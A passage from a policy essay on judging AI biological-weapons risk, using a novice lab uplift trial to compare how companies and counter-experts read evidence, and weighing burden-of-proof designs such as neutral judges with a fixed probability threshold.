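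Those 29 may have been unusually able, so other beginners with good advice might do worse. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. If the newer models raised the chance of a dangerous effect from 13 to 40 percent, the regulator should act at a cost ratio of only 1.5. No trial supports the 40 percent figure, and a new trial could be slow. According to METR, this trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year.

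### Two ways to quote the same results

A company that wants to release a model and a counter-expert who wants to stop it could both quote this trial accurately:

| Result | The company | The counter-expert |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 percent finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6 percent without | AI didn't help people build a virus | Nine successes can't show whether it helped |
| Pooled estimate of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | The interval includes no effect at all | The best estimate is positive, and the effect could be more than double |
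| Experts predicted 27 percent with AI | Experts overestimate the danger | They also overestimated people without AI, so the tasks were simply harder than expected |
| The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps | Partial progress doesn't produce a virus | AI helped people past the early obstacles |
| Among regular attenders, 80 percent with AI grew cells successfully, 63 percent without | This is one favorable comparison among several | The difference is statistically significant |

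Both columns leave out information a judge would need. The company doesn't mention that the trial was too small, and the counter-expert doesn't mention that participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

A counter-expert and the company could also choose different studies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet. The counter-expert would quote that figure, and the company would reply that answering questions isn't laboratory work. The laboratory trial supports the company's reply for mid-2025 models.

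Each side could also object to the funding. The trial's supporters included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. The Forum is an industry group whose members include the three companies that made the models, and Sentinel Bio works to reduce biological risks. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

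AI companies have conflicting reasons to describe their models as safe or as powerful. A finding of danger can delay a release, upset customers and invite regulation. But a warning that a model might help build a biological weapon is also evidence to investors that the model knows a lot of biology. Outsiders should therefore be ready to challenge a company's claims of danger as well as its claims of safety.

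The companies' statements reflect both motives. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said the answers biosecurity experts had found alarming drew on public information and did not enable real-world harm. Yet Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that all three strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training develop biological weapons. The two positions are compatible, since a company can take precautions against a danger it thinks unlikely.

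In July 2025, for example, OpenAI classed ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, as "High" in biology and switched on the matching safeguards, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Under this practice, the safeguards apply unless the company can show that the model isn't dangerous.

This reverses the burden of proof that protected the tobacco companies, but OpenAI adopted it voluntarily and applies it itself. The company also loses little by following it at the "High" level, because it can still sell the model. At the "Critical" level, where OpenAI's framework calls for a halt in development, the company would have a much stronger reason to decide that it *can* rule the danger out, so a counter-expert is probably most useful there.

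"Cannot rule out" also needs a probability threshold. Taken literally, it covers any danger with a probability above zero, so a company could never show that its model was safe enough. A challenger who insists on the literal meaning is demanding certainty of safety, just as the tobacco industry demanded certainty of harm. If missing a real danger would be 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, then "cannot rule out" should mean a probability above 1 percent.

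### The case against alarm

Skeptics have a reasonable case on biological weapons, the danger that companies have studied most. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the warnings rest on limited evidence. Successful biological attacks are very rare, because few people want to carry one out and those who do seldom have the training or the money. Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that AI will supply the missing skill. But in the novice trial, more than 90 percent of participants with AI failed to complete the core tasks, even with unlimited attempts and a fully equipped laboratory. Olvera adds that the participants worked with a virus simpler than influenza and did not have to spread anything.

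SecureBio's scientists disagree about how reassuring this is. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. People who work on biosecurity may be inclined to see danger, but the reanalysis of the trial gives their argument some support, because wrong advice caused part of the failure and advice can improve quickly.

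A second objection is that the decision rule seems to justify almost any restriction, at almost any probability of harm, if a challenger can claim that missing a threat would kill millions of people. The remedy is to count the harm from restrictions in the same way as the harm from missed threats. Some scientists told The New York Times that tighter limits on AI in biology could slow the search for new drugs, and those delays could also lead to deaths. The challenger should also have to describe how the harm would occur. The National Academies appendix similarly favors cautious assumptions only where they are scientifically plausible.

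Lower standards of evidence also help people with bad ideas. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, argues that governments with looser standards would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules. The author nonetheless thinks the usual standards may be too slow for AI. In climate science, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius first estimated global warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, 94 years before the UN climate panel's first report. Even a good experiment on AI may stop working as the tools change. When METR tried to repeat a trial on programmers with newer tools, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their normal tasks without AI.

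### One team, two teams or a judge

A regulator could appoint a single team to argue that a danger is greater than the company claims. This approach is suited to reviewing a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but not a finding that it has one. Team B argued that the Soviet threat was greater than the official estimate, which already overstated it.

With two teams pushing in opposite directions, nobody would have to guess which way the company is wrong, and each team could catch the other's mistakes. But both teams' estimates can drift far from the median. In the earlier example with five quantities, one team could report a risk 243 times the median and the other a risk 243 times below it. Their answers would differ by a factor of about 59,000, while the real 10th and 90th percentiles differ by a factor of about 140. Like the mock jurors, a regulator might come to distrust both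 teams. Two teams would also need twice as many people from a very small field.

The most promising design seems to be a fixed burden of proof with neutral judges. Before anyone saw the evidence, officials would decide how much worse it is to miss a real danger than to act on a false one, because that is a value judgment. If they decided it was nine times worse, for example, they would act on any danger with a probability above 10 percent. The company would then defend its finding, a counter-expert would contest it, and the judges would report only the probability. Both sides would have to give full ranges for each quantity, so that nobody could multiply five high values together.

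With that 10 percent limit, the novice trial would have been a close case. The estimate for a typical task implies a 13 percent chance of a dangerous effect, which would require safeguards, but the estimate for the core tasks implies only 7 percent. The two sides would have to argue about which estimate better represents what an attacker would need to do, and how far newer models have changed it. That would be more useful than arguing about whether the trial "found an effect".

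Judges could still cheat by choosing the safeguards they want and reporting a probability to match. Published reasons would make this easier to spot but wouldn't prevent it. The probability would also look more exact than it is, since it depends on a rough approximation and on treating a doubling as the danger point.

The limit can vary by release. METR's post suggests running large trials about every six months and adjusting safeguards afterward, but only for models whose release a company can reverse. When a company publishes a model's weights, a missed danger does more harm, so the regulator should act on a lower probability.
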